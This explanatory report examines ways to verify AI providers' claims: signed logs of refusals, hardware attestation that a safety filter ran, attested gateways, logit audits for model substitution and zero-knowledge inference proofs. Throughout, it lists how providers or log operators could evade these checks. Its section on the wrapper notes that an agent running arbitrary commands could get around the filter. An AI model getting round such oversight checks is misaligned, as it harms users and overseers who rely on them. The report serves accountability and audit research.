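Under Kamimura's rules, the system records an ATTEMPT when it receives a request. It later records exactly one outcome, which is DENY if it refused, GENERATE if it produced the content, or ERROR if something broke. Each outcome includes the identifying number of its ATTEMPT.

Suppose a man uploads a colleague's photograph and asks for a sexualised version. The ATTEMPT would contain the time, the name of the system, the type of input (text and an image) and a hash of his words. The record must not store the words themselves. If the system refuses, it adds a DENY, which might give the category "non-consensual intimate imagery" and a score of 0.94. To check the refusal, an auditor needs both statements and their receipts. She verifies the signatures and confirms that the numbers match and that the DENY isn't dated before the ATTEMPT.

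Many of the most informative fields are optional, including the model, the policy, the reason for a refusal and the hash of any image produced, so a provider could follow the draft and still publish records of refusals without reasons.

The distinction between DENY and ERROR would have helped the Reuters reporters, who couldn't tell what some of Grok's replies meant. With access to such a log, they could at least have seen how xAI classed each reply. But xAI would still have chosen the label, so a filter crash could appear in the log as a refusal.

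The system must create the ATTEMPT before any safety check begins. Otherwise a provider could wait for the result and record only the requests that its filter had handled well. In the August draft, version 03, Kamimura wrote that this rule "prevents" selective logging. Version 04 drops the word and claims only that an auditor can spot an ATTEMPT with no outcome.

The correction was justified, and the rule is weaker still if the provider is slow to register its records. A record commits the provider only once it is registered, because until then the provider can delete it without anyone else having seen it. For the most basic use, Kamimura suggests registering events once a day, by which time the provider would know the outcome of nearly every request. A dishonest provider could then delete the embarrassing records and register the rest. Registering within seconds, as Kamimura suggests for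 high-assurance use, would give it much less opportunity to do this.

### When the totals balance

Kamimura calls the main check the completeness invariant. The number of attempts must equal the number of outcomes:

$$|\text{ATTEMPT}| = |\text{DENY}| + |\text{GENERATE}| + |\text{ERROR}|.$$

Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests. It refuses 120, answers 870 and fails on 10. These add up to 1,000, so the totals balance. The table shows what happens for different kinds of error in the log.

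| What the log leaves out or gets wrong | Attempts | Refusals | Generations | Errors | Do the totals balance? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 120 | 870 | 10 | Yes |
| The outcome of one answered request | 1,000 | 120 | 869 | 10 | No |
| One answered request and its outcome, deleted after registration | 999 | 120 | 869 | 10 | Yes |
| One answered request and its outcome, never registered | 999 | 120 | 869 | 10 | Yes |
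| One answered request, recorded as a refusal | 1,000 | 121 | 869 | 10 | Yes |

An auditor can find any ATTEMPT that has no recorded outcome. A missing outcome isn't always a sign of dishonesty, because the request may still be waiting for a human reviewer. The auditor has to match the records one by one instead of comparing totals, because the totals would still be equal if one request had two outcomes and another had none.

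If a request is deleted together with its outcome, the equation still holds, but an auditor who kept an earlier root of the Merkle tree could detect the deletion by asking for a consistency proof, which the operator couldn't supply. If the provider never registered either record, however, the tree would still be consistent. Kamimura acknowledges that the draft can't detect this.

The provider can also distort the log by adding requests of its own. If it sent its system 4,000 requests that the filter was certain to refuse, the log would show 4,120 refusals out of 5,000 attempts, and the refusal rate would rise from 12% to 82%. Every record would be genuine and the totals would balance. A published refusal rate would therefore mean little without evidence of who made the requests.

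### Looking for unlogged requests

An auditor needs evidence from outside the log to find requests that the provider never logged, as with the gaps in Copilot's audit log. She could make test requests from ordinary accounts, hash their wording and look for the hashes in the log. If the provider left out 1% of requests at random, 300 tests would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing request. A dishonest provider wouldn't choose at random, though, and might recognise the test accounts.

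With Grok, X itself could have served as the second record. An auditor could have taken a thousand images that Grok posted publicly, hashed each one and looked for a matching GENERATE. Any image without a match would have needed an explanation. This would have worked only if xAI had filled in the optional image hash and calculated it from the exact file that appeared on X, because resizing or compressing an image changes its hash. The method wouldn't have helped with images people made privately in the app.

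In version 03, Kamimura called trusted execution environments and attestation (covered in the next section) a route to "complete prevention" of unlogged requests. Version 04 still recommends considering them but adds that they don't by themselves establish that a provider logged everything. The hardware can help show which program handled a request, but the provider may have sent other requests to a different computer.

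### A dishonest log operator

A dishonest transparency service could keep two versions of the log and show them to different people, which is called equivocation or a split view. If a woman complains that Grok altered her photograph, the operator could show her a log that contains a GENERATE for the image and show the regulator another in which the same request ended in a DENY. Each log has its own root, and all its inclusion and consistency proofs are valid, so neither the woman nor the regulator can discover the deception alone.

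Verifiers can discover whether an operator has shown them different logs by comparing signed roots. If the operator has signed two different roots for a log of the same length, anyone can verify both signatures and see that it presented two histories. If one log is longer, they can ask for a consistency proof between the two. Kamimura recommends that verifiers routinely exchange signed roots, which is known as gossiping. A signed root takes up only about a hundred bytes, so the main difficulty is finding people who will keep comparing them. An abused user is unlikely to do this herself, but a journalist or charity might.

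Kamimura also says that the draft doesn't protect against a provider and a log operator who work together. They could insert a refusal today and date it last January, or delete a month of awkward records and build a new tree. Old receipts would expose the deletion, but Kamimura asks the provider to store them. A user would be much better protected if she received her own copy of the receipt at the time of the request.

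One remedy is to register every event with several operators, so that the provider would have to corrupt them all, but using three operators means roughly three times as many registrations and receipts. A cheaper remedy is to send each new root to an independent time-stamping company or publish it on a public ledger. One root an hour is only 24 a day, and each root fixes every earlier entry. The operator could still rearrange entries received since the last published root, and a dated root doesn't reveal requests that nobody registered.

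The amount of data is manageable even for a service as busy as Grok was. If each of the 4.4 million public images had come from its own request, xAI would have had to record 8.8 million events in nine days, or about 11 per second, plus refusals and errors. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core in 2009. An inclusion proof for a log of 8.8 million entries needs 24 hashes, so proofs for all of them would take up about seven gigabytes. Staff to run the system, protect the signing keys and answer auditors would probably cost far more than storage.

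Kamimura suggests minimum retention periods ranging from six months to five years. Version 03 described the middle level, with registration within minutes and at least two years of storage, as suitable for compliance with laws such as the EU AI Act. Version 04 says that following it doesn't by itself establish compliance with any law.

### Guessing the prompt

The draft logs hashes of prompts instead of the prompts themselves, partly so that the log doesn't become a collection of abusive text. But many people asked Grok for much the same thing, so an attacker could hash likely requests and look for matches in the log, just as the employer could with applicants' email addresses. The log may also contain a hashed user identity and a session number that links requests, so an attacker who identified one request could learn what else the same person had asked for.

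Kamimura suggests limiting who can search the log, how often they can search it, and how long the provider keeps the records. These measures protect users but make the log less useful as public evidence. If only approved auditors can read it, fewer people can compare roots or look for missing images. Limits on searching don't help once somebody has copied the whole log.

Another common technique, which Kamimura doesn't suggest for this problem, is to add a long random number to the prompt before hashing it. An attacker then has to guess the number as well as the words. The provider would have to give that number to the user or an auditor before either could match a prompt to its record, and a provider with something to hide could claim to have lost the number.

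Kamimura recommends keeping the list that connects names with hashed identities outside the log and under strict access controls. If the provider encrypts that list, it can later destroy the key, which makes the names unreadable without changing the tree. But the pattern of times and sessions remains, and it may be enough to identify someone who uses the service at unusual hours.

### What a refusal proves

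A valid record shows that the provider claimed to have refused a request, and roughly when it made the claim. Kamimura says it doesn't show that the refusal was correct. If a filter refused a swimwear shop's request to change the colour of a bikini in a photograph of the shop's model, the record would look the same as one for a justified refusal. To judge the decision, an auditor needs the prompt and the photograph, not just a hash, but the provider may have deleted them or may not want to hand them over.

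The record doesn't prove that the user never received the image. If a programming error let the image through after the filter had flagged it, as happened with a few words of text in Anthropic's first round of red-teaming, the log could contain a properly signed DENY for an image that was already on X. A user who had saved the image could challenge the record, but the woman in the photograph might never learn that the image or the record existed.

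Kamimura argues that outsiders could not check whether Grok's claimed safeguards worked. This is true of real users' requests, but the Reuters reporters learned a good deal from 98 test requests. Their test was inexpensive, needed no cooperation from xAI, and showed which images Grok would produce. A refusal log would have covered far more requests, but in less depth. It could have helped establish how many requests xAI claimed to have refused before and after the new curbs, and whether anyone later changed those figures.

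Regulators would also have needed evidence beyond a log of Grok's refusals. Ofcom has been examining how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how X decided what to do with those reports. The log would cover none of these, because X's staff would have made those decisions before the requests arrived or after the images appeared.

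## Proof-of-guardrail: hardware evidence that a filter ran

Kamimura's signed records would show what a provider claims its filter did. An outsider who doubts the claim needs evidence that the company can't write itself, and the hardware that ran the filter can supply some. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe a prototype from March 2026 that uses such hardware to show that a particular filter ran when an agent produced a particular answer. ("Guardrail" is their word for the filter.)

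### From loading the program to checking the answer

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operator's software. Phones use them to protect cryptographic keys and fingerprint checks, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing". The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program it loaded.

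Suppose a public program $f$ takes a user's question $x$ and some secret material $s$, such as a company's private instructions to its agent, and produces the response $r = f(x, s)$. The user wants to know that this program produced the response she received. The procedure has four steps:

1. The hardware loads $f$ and computes $m$, a hash of the program, known as its measurement.
2. The program produces $r$ and computes a second hash, $d = \text{Hash}(x, r)$.
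3. The program hands $d$ to the hardware, which puts $m$ and $d$ into one document and signs it. Certificates link the signing key to the platform's owner, such as Amazon or Intel.
4. The verifier, who may be the user herself, checks the signature with the platform's public key. She compares $m$ with the measurement she has calculated from the published program. Then she hashes her own copies of the question and the response and checks that the result equals $d$.

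She needs all three checks. Without a valid signature, anyone could have written the document. The measurement certifies which software is on the machine but not what that software then computed, as *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) explains, so she also needs $d$. But the hardware signs whatever value of $d$ the program supplies. She can rely on $d$ only because $m$ identifies a program whose code she can read, and that code calculates $d$ from the real question and response. A program that supplied a false $d$ would have a different $m$.

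The document doesn't reveal $s$, so the company can keep its instructions private. But the user needs something to compare $m$ with, so either she or an expert has to turn the published source code into exactly the program that the hardware measured.

### A public filter around a private agent

Jin and colleagues want to catch a deployer who advertises a filter but skips it, misconfigures it or runs a weakened version. Deployers often regard their agents' instructions as trade secrets, so only a wrapper program has to be public. The wrapper contains the filter and its settings, and all the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls pass through it. The hardware measures the wrapper before the private agent loads as the secret $s$, so $m$ covers the filter but not the agent.

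The prototype protects OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its model. It runs in a Nitro Enclave, Amazon's version of a trusted execution environment. Inside the enclave, a small server is the agent's only connection to a model and applies the filter to everything that passes through. The researchers tried two filters. Llama Guard 3 checks for unsafe content, while Loki picks out factual claims in an answer and searches the web to check them.

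In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, a user with $20,000 in savings asks whether to put all of it into a newly launched crypto token, and wants the answer attested. The agent advises against it and writes in a short summary that the hardware has verified the response. The summary alone is not proof, because an agent with no filter could write the same words. The user has to request the full attestation, which ordinary software adds to the chat, and check it on a computer she trusts.

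This version also leaves $x$ out of $d$, so the attestation covers the answer but not the question. That hardly matters for a long answer that mentions the token and the $20,000, but a bare "no" could be the answer to any yes-or-no question.

### Tests, delays and cost

The researchers simulated three kinds of tampering, and the checks detected all of them:

| What the researchers altered | Which check failed | Detected |
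|---|---|---:|
| A line of the filter's code | Measurement $m$ | 10 of 10 |
| A random byte of the attestation | Signature | 100 of 100 |
| The response shown to the user | Hash $d$ | 100 of 100 |

The software performed well, as expected, since hashes and signatures are designed to detect such changes. The trials don't measure how well the wrapper or the hardware would withstand a determined attacker.

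The enclave slowed everything down by 25–38%, mainly because of extra encryption and the proxies that carry its network traffic:

| Task | Ordinary machine | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Response, content-safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Response, fact-checking test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

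Creating an attestation took about another 98 milliseconds, and checking one took about 5. For a chatbot with the content filter, the total delay is about one second. With the fact checker, it is closer to five seconds, on top of the 18 the user would have waited anyway. Response times varied widely, so the percentages are rough.

The enclave needed a machine with enough memory to hold the filter's whole software environment. That machine costs $0.192 an hour, more than 18 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary one. Over a month, the bill is about $140 instead of $8, a difference that might matter to a hobbyist running a free Telegram bot but would hardly matter to a bank. Neither figure includes the deployer's payments for model calls.

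Six of the seven authors work for Sahara AI, a company that presents the prototype as ClawGuard. Sahara AI advertises a "minimal latency cost", which understates the 25–38% increase. But the paper openly describes the system's weaknesses, and Sahara AI also acknowledges in its *ClawGuard* post that the proof doesn't guarantee perfect safety.

### A valid proof with a harmful answer

In the researchers' own test, Llama Guard 3 found only 54% of the unsafe items. The other 46% could have gone out with valid proofs, because the filter ran on them but misclassified them as safe.

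The published rates also allow an estimate of how much the proof should reassure a user. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 11% of the safe items, and 59% of everything it flagged was unsafe. If $u$ is the share of unsafe items in the test, then

$$\frac{0.54\,u}{0.54\,u + 0.11\,(1 - u)} = 0.59,$$

which gives $u \approx 0.23$. Out of 1,000 items, about 227 would be unsafe, and the filter would miss 104 of them. It would pass 792 items in all, so about 13% of the items it passed would be unsafe. Knowing that the filter ran and passed an item therefore lowers the chance of harm from 23% to 13%. That is useful, but a user who sees a cryptographic proof beside an answer may well expect a risk close to zero. (The test collection contained an unusually large share of unsafe material, so neither percentage applies to ordinary conversations.)

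Loki did better at its own task, catching 81% of false claims, but it also rejected 39% of true ones. A deployer who blocked every claim Loki rejected would lose many correct answers.

Anthropic's classifiers, trained for a narrow range of weapons-related content, show that a filter can do much better on its chosen subject. Proof that a better filter ran would be more valuable. Jin and colleagues recommend that users ask for proofs of filters that researchers have tested and generally consider good, since most people can't judge a filter from its code. This is sensible advice, but it means users rely on the researchers' opinion of the filter as well as on the cryptography.

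### The filter model ran somewhere else

Llama Guard 3 is a language model, and in these experiments it ran outside the enclave. The wrapper sent text to it through OpenRouter, an outside service that passes requests to companies that host models. The attestation therefore covers the code that called the filter and acted on its verdict, but not the model that produced the verdict. If OpenRouter had used a different model, or had answered "safe" every time, all three checks would still have succeeded.

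The wrapper's public code shows which outside services it contacts, and the wrapper can check that it has reached the genuine OpenRouter. Jin and colleagues leave the verifier to decide whether to trust that service. A simple filter, such as a fixed list of forbidden tool calls, avoids the need to trust an outside service because it fits entirely in the wrapper. Llama Guard 3 has eight billion parameters, which take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, so running it inside the enclave would require a larger and more expensive machine.

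Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, sketches an attestation that would cover more of the system:

$$R = \text{Sign}_K\big(H(\theta),\, H(\mathcal{I}),\, H(\mathcal{S}),\, H(C),\, t\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal{I}$ for any rules that filter or steer its output, $\mathcal{S}$ for the settings that control how it picks each token, $C$ for the software that runs it, and $t$ for the time. One signed statement contains a hash of each. If whoever hosted Llama Guard issued such a statement, a verifier could check the filter model as well as the wrapper.

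But providers would have to offer this, and in September 2026 the largest ones didn't. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI offered attested answers through their developer APIs. Nvidia already sells processors with the necessary features, so the paper attributes the absence to the companies' product decisions rather than to missing technology.

Camargo points out that even a complete attestation can show that a declared policy ran, but not that the policy is fair or lawful. In the prototype, for example, the private instructions could tell a financial agent to favour one broker. Llama Guard would probably classify the recommendation as safe, and the proof would still be valid.

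### What a dishonest deployer can still do

The filter has to be public so that users can calculate its measurement. A malicious deployer can therefore study it and privately look for harmful answers that it passes. Anthropic keeps its filters secret, which denies attackers this advantage but leaves its customers with no public code to compare with a measurement. An independent auditor could inspect a secret filter and publish only its hash. Jin and colleagues wanted to avoid depending on an auditor, since the users of a bot on a chat platform may have no auditor they all trust.

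The wrapper may also contain mistakes. OpenClaw can run commands on a computer, and the private part of the agent loads after the hardware takes its measurement. If the agent could run arbitrary commands inside the enclave, it might get around the filter without changing $m$. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the deployer add only text, such as instructions, and no executable code. Their guarantee depends on either this restriction or a wrapper without such flaws, and the tampering trials tested neither.

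A proof for one answer also does not cover the next. A deployer could run a filtered agent in the enclave and an unfiltered one elsewhere, and supply attestations only for the first. To notice this, a user would have to demand an attestation for every answer, not just once. An outsider who never saw the conversations would face the same problem as with refusal logs.

### Trusting the hardware

In the prototype, Amazon owns the servers, designed the enclave system and signs the attestations. The researchers regard this as an advantage because the deployer already depends on Amazon, so nobody has to trust an additional company. This arrangement works well if the user suspects an unknown bot's owner and has no particular reason to suspect Amazon. If she thinks the two might cooperate, the signature gives her little extra assurance. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) makes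 the general point that attestation changes what must be trusted but doesn't remove the need for trust. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), one then has to trust, among other things, the chip maker's master keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel leaks.

In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could defeat these protections on current Intel and AMD chips. Intel, in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), replied that physical attacks are outside the scope of their products. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) objects that physical access is exactly what such hardware is supposed to guard against.

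How much this matters depends on who owns the machine. A Telegram bot's owner who rents a server from Amazon normally has no physical access to it, but a large provider that attests to software on its own servers does, and the attestation is meant to establish that provider's honesty. Some known flaws don't require physical access. Tom's Hardware reports one in AMD's system, published in 2026, that could let a dishonest cloud company forge attestations.

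### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already uses attestation in a consumer product. When an iPhone needs a larger model than it can run, it can send the request to Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers Apple announced in June 2024. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that nobody else, including its own staff, can read the request, and that the servers keep no user data after they answer.

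Before sending anything, the phone asks for the servers' attestations. It encrypts the request so that only servers whose measurements appear in a public log can read it. The log is append-only, so Apple can't quietly remove an entry later. Apple also publishes the corresponding software, so researchers can compare its measurement with the log and look for code that would break Apple's promises.

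This is much easier for users than proof-of-guardrail, because the phone runs the check automatically before any data leaves it. A Telegram user learns that a check has failed only after she has sent her question and received an answer.

Outside scrutiny can lag, though, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days after a log entry to publish the software. Until then, the phone can confirm that a server runs a listed version, but researchers may not know what that version does. If it turned out to copy users' requests, the log would prove that Apple had approved it, which is a strong deterrent but wouldn't get the data back.

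Apple also takes physical attacks more seriously than is usual, judging by the chip makers' replies. Before sealing its servers, it photographs their components in high resolution, and an outside observer monitors part of the later checks. In case someone compromises a server anyway, another company's relay hides the phone's internet address, and only a small subset of the servers can read each request. An attacker who controlled one server could read some requests but couldn't choose whose.

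The independent evidence is less detailed than Apple's own account. Before the launch, *PCC* (2024), a review by the security company Trail of Bits, reported the cryptographer Matthew Green's concern that it was unclear how much of the machine-learning software Apple would release. In October 2024, Apple released the software for key components, some of the source code and a tool for running the system on a Mac. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* also offers rewards for finding flaws. Researchers can therefore test a lot themselves, but they still rely on Apple for the chips and the keys.

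That last dependence has changed for some requests. In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, where it uses Intel and Nvidia processors and a Google security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, every component that could leak user data if compromised now needs attestations that trace back to at least two independent companies, so forging one company's signature would no longer be enough. Apple said these protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview.

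Private Cloud Compute protects privacy but does not guarantee that a content filter ran. It also keeps no general log of requests, so an investigation like Anthropic's into GTG-1002 would be impossible.

### A gateway that signs its route

Many companies reach models through a gateway, a service such as OpenRouter that offers many providers through one connection. The gateway chooses which provider gets each request and writes the records it bills from. A dishonest gateway could use a cheaper model than the customer ordered, hide the change and charge the full price. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, put the part of the gateway that chooses where requests go inside a trusted execution environment.

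The customer first checks the program's attestation, then sends the program a set of conditions called a contract. For example, the gateway must start with provider A and may switch to provider B only if A times out. The gateway's operator also sets conditions, and the program permits only what both sides allow. The program then contacts the provider over an encrypted connection, so the operator's ordinary software never has access to the request or the answer.

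When the answer is complete, the program signs a record of every attempt, the provider and route used, the amount of text the provider reported, the price and a hash of the whole response. The customer's software checks the record against the contract and the answer it received. In one test, the researchers deleted a failed first attempt from a record, leaving only the successful second one, and the software rejected the altered record. Checking only whether the providers were permitted would not have caught the deletion, because both providers were on the permitted list.

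The customer can also recalculate the bill from the provider's token counts and the agreed prices per million tokens. Suppose the prices are $2 for ordinary input, $0.20 for input from a cache and $10 for output (all invented), and a request has 10,000 input tokens, 4,000 of them cached, and 1,000 output tokens. In dollars, the charge is

$$\frac{6{,}000 \times 2 + 4{,}000 \times 0.20 + 1{,}000 \times 10}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.0228,$$

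or 2.28 cents. This check prevents the gateway from inflating the price, but a provider that overstated its token count would still be overpaid.

Wang and Tian ran the program in an Amazon enclave and sent 30 live requests through it, all of which ended with a valid record. This shows that the design can work with a real provider, though a system that failed one time in ten would still complete all 30 requests about 4% of the time. Each live request had only one permitted route, so they tested switching between providers only with simulated providers. In a separate speed test, the gateway's checks and encryption added less than half a millisecond when it handled one request at a time. That figure isn't comparable with the 25–38% for proof-of-guardrail, because the speed test ran on an ordinary computer without an enclave.

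The operator can still withhold a record, which the customer would notice but an outside auditor might not. Wang and Tian's guarantee also doesn't cover physical attacks on the hardware.

The signed route ends at the provider. The live requests named the model "gpt-5.5", and the records can show that the gateway requested it from the genuine provider, but not which model the provider then ran.

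## IMMACULATE: checking which model answered

Even if the gateway is honest, a provider could answer a request for "gpt-5.5" with a smaller model and write "gpt-5.5" in its own log. The customer sees only the text, which usually looks fine even when it comes from a cheaper model. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to catch a provider that does this often, without making it reveal its model or prove every answer.

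Guo and colleagues consider three ways a provider could cheat. In model substitution, the provider runs a cheaper model than it claims. In aggressive quantization, it runs the right model but stores the numbers less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of 16, which saves memory and time. In overbilling, it reports more tokens than the model produced. Overbilling is easy with reasoning models, because providers often charge for reasoning that the customer never sees. The paper cites forum complaints about models that seemed to get worse under the same name, but these anecdotes don't establish that any provider cheated.

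### Why comparing answers is weak evidence

A customer can't check a closed model by asking a trusted copy the same question and comparing the answers, because nobody outside the company has a copy. Even with a copy, the answers could differ because models normally choose their words partly at random. With the random choices fixed, rounding in the computer's arithmetic can still make two honest runs differ.

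Different chips add a model's numbers in different orders, and rounding makes their results differ slightly. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. When two possible next tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

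In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests on two generations of Nvidia processor, the A100 and the H100. None of the records matched exactly, although the models' scores differed by only about 0.0000001. Each record included both the scores and the text, so the text of the answers may often have been identical.

Statistical tests on many answers can allow for such differences. But Guo and colleagues point out that these tests need many queries, and that a provider can make them less reliable by substituting models at random. The tests also can't detect overbilling, because it doesn't change the text.

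### Committing before the audit

IMMACULATE has four steps:

1. The provider publishes a hash of its reference model, which is the full-precision version of the model it claims to run.
2. For every request, the provider runs its ordinary version and saves the logits, which here are the scores for each possible next token. It returns the answer, the token count and a hash of the saved logits.
3. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. After she receives an answer, she reveals who she is and demands a proof.
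4. The provider runs the reference model on her request and calculates how far its logits differ from the saved ones. It proves that it used the published model, that the saved logits match the hash, and that the answer and token count follow from them. The auditor receives the differences but not the model.

The provider must send the hash in step 2, which commits it to those logits, before the auditor reveals herself. Otherwise, a provider that had answered with a small model could run the reference model afterwards and submit the reference model's logits. With the commitment, the provider would have to run the reference model for every request, which would cost as much as it hoped to save.

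Guo and colleagues conclude that a provider cheating to save money gains nothing by committing to false logits. They exclude providers willing to spend extra, such as those that pay to slant certain answers. They also assume that the provider can't recognise the auditor's requests, since it could otherwise answer those honestly and cheat everyone else.

The published hash also doesn't establish that the reference model performs well. A provider could advertise one model's test scores and publish the hash of a weaker model. To rule this out, someone would have to test the model behind the hash, with the same kind of proof.

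### The logit distance distribution

In step 4, the reference model processes the tokens that the provider's version chose instead of writing its own answer. Otherwise, one different token could change the rest of the answer. Software then compares the two sets of logits at every token.

One way to compare them is to convert both sets into probabilities, $p$ and $p^*$, and calculate the total variation distance:

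$$\mathrm{TV}(p, p^*) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_v |p(v) - p^*(v)|,$$

where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. Suppose the reference model gives three tokens probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the provider's version gives them 55%, 35% and 10%. The distance is $\frac{1}{2}(0.15 + 0.15 + 0) = 0.15$. Guo and colleagues call the collection of these distances the logit distance distribution, or LDD.

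Rounding in an honest run produces many tiny distances but very few large ones. The auditor therefore counts the tokens whose distance exceeds one threshold, and flags the answer if their share exceeds another. With made-up thresholds of 0.1 and 2%, she would flag a 500-token answer if at least 11 tokens had distances above 0.1.

The researchers tested four open-weight models on school mathematics and two sets of factual questions. Honest runs used 16-bit numbers. The last column gives the range across the three sets of questions.

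| Claimed model | What actually ran | Tokens with distance above 0.1, honest run | Tokens with distance above 0.1, cheating run | Cheating answers flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 70B | 8-bit version | 0.017% | 1.7% | 5.3–9.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | 0.017% | 11% | 42–99% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8-bit version | 0.17% | 4.8% | 1.3–3.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | 0.17% | 28% | 96–97% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8-bit version | 0.074% | 5.5% | 2.0–5.0% |
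| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 8-bit version | 0.0066% | 1.6% | 3.0–10.3% |

A smaller model is fairly easy to recognise from one answer. Most answers from 8-bit models pass the check, partly because the researchers set strict thresholds to avoid accusing honest providers. They estimate that fewer than one honest answer in 100,000 would be flagged. They tested only thousands of answers and flagged no honest ones, so the estimate depends on a statistical model of rare events. With looser thresholds, the estimate for Qwen3-32B rose to six in 100,000.

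Guo and colleagues didn't test overbilling, but they argue that it is mathematically a kind of model substitution, because a model that produces dummy tokens is a different model. That seems right for dummy tokens, but a provider could also let the genuine model reason for longer than necessary, and the proof would correctly confirm the inflated token count.

### How many answers to audit

Let $c$ be the share of answers that the provider substitutes, and $d$ the chance that an audit recognises a substituted answer. The formula for repeated injection attempts then gives the chance that an auditor who checks $n$ random answers catches at least one:

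$$1 - (1 - cd)^n.$$

If the provider substitutes 1% of answers and the auditor recognises every substitute she checks, 300 audits give her a 95% chance of catching at least one, the same chance as for finding requests missing from a refusal log. 300 audits work as well for a service that gives a billion answers as for one that gives a million.

Imperfect recognition makes the audit much larger. With the 42% recognition rate for the Llama substitution on its hardest set of questions, she would need about 710 audits for the same 95%, and with the 1.3% rate for 8-bit Qwen3-32B, about 23,000. With that many audits, one flag is no longer convincing, since an honest provider could have up to about a 20% chance of being flagged by accident.

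Guo and colleagues suggest running 3,000 audits a day and failing a provider that gets more than three flags. An honest provider would fail on fewer than one day in ten million. They assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests. At 10%, if audits recognise 1% of the substitutions, the provider gets three flags a day on average and has about a 35% chance of failing on any given day. If the days are independent, it has a 95% chance of failing at least once in a week.

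This daily limit rarely catches a provider that cheats less often. A provider that cheats on 1% of requests would average 0.3 flags a day from its cheating and would fail on fewer than one day in 2,000. Over a month, it would collect about nine such flags, while an honest provider would expect fewer than one. The auditor should therefore also add up the flags over a longer period, as well as judging each day separately.

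Saving and hashing the logits reduced the number of tokens an honest provider processed per second by 0.3–1%. Generating a proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as generating the original answer. If a service handles a billion similar requests a day, 3,000 proofs add less than 0.3% to its total running time. But if it handles only a million requests a day, the proofs take longer than all the answers combined.

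Those proofs also relied on a trusted execution environment in an Intel processor, so in the version Guo and colleagues tested, the auditor has to trust Intel. They say their design doesn't need trusted hardware, which is true in principle because the provider could use a cryptographic proof instead.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check that a statement is true without seeing the secret data behind it. Here the statement is that the model with a certain published hash produced this answer from this prompt, and the secret data is the model's weights. The verifier has to trust cryptographic assumptions instead of a chip maker.

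These proofs use random checks to avoid repeating the whole computation. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$, gives $C$. A verifier can choose a random column of numbers $r$ and check whether

$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

This takes far less work than multiplying $A$ by $B$, and a wrong $C$ almost certainly fails if she chooses $r$ from a large enough range. Much of a language model's computation consists of such multiplications. A full proof uses more elaborate checks, which also cover the other operations and confirm that each step starts from the previous step's result. The provider commits to the intermediate results, so the verifier doesn't have to see the tables.

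Until recently, these proofs were far too slow for language models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a time of 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model and an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer.

In November 2026, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reported much lower costs. Proving a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost about 6.4 cents. The proof is about 135 mebibytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Generating proofs with Sable still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens.

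Sable avoids the rounding problem by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, so honest runs agree exactly. The provider then has to serve that version. Its most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions, so a customer would notice some differences in wording. On two standard tests, whole-number versions of two other Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals.

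Sable is also not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so he recommends Sable for open-weight models. Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the weights. According to Solberg, FlashProve proved computations by Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters, at about 111 tokens per second on one H100. But by default, each proof checks only one token, the model's most likely choice after a passage of 1,024 tokens. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the provider cuts short still verifies as a shorter reply.

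FlashProve can also serve only a limited number of batches per commitment to the weights. *FlashProve-Next* describes a design for commercial services that removes this limit but needs at least 32 bytes of storage per parameter. For a model as large as Maverick, that is nearly 13 terabytes.

At Sable's price, a service with a million 4,096-token requests a day would pay $64,000 a day to prove them all, but only about $19 to prove a sample of 300. That sample would be enough to catch a provider that altered 1% of its answers, because an exact proof fails for any answer the committed model wouldn't have given. IMMACULATE needs more audits because it has to tolerate rounding, but it lets the provider keep serving its ordinary model.

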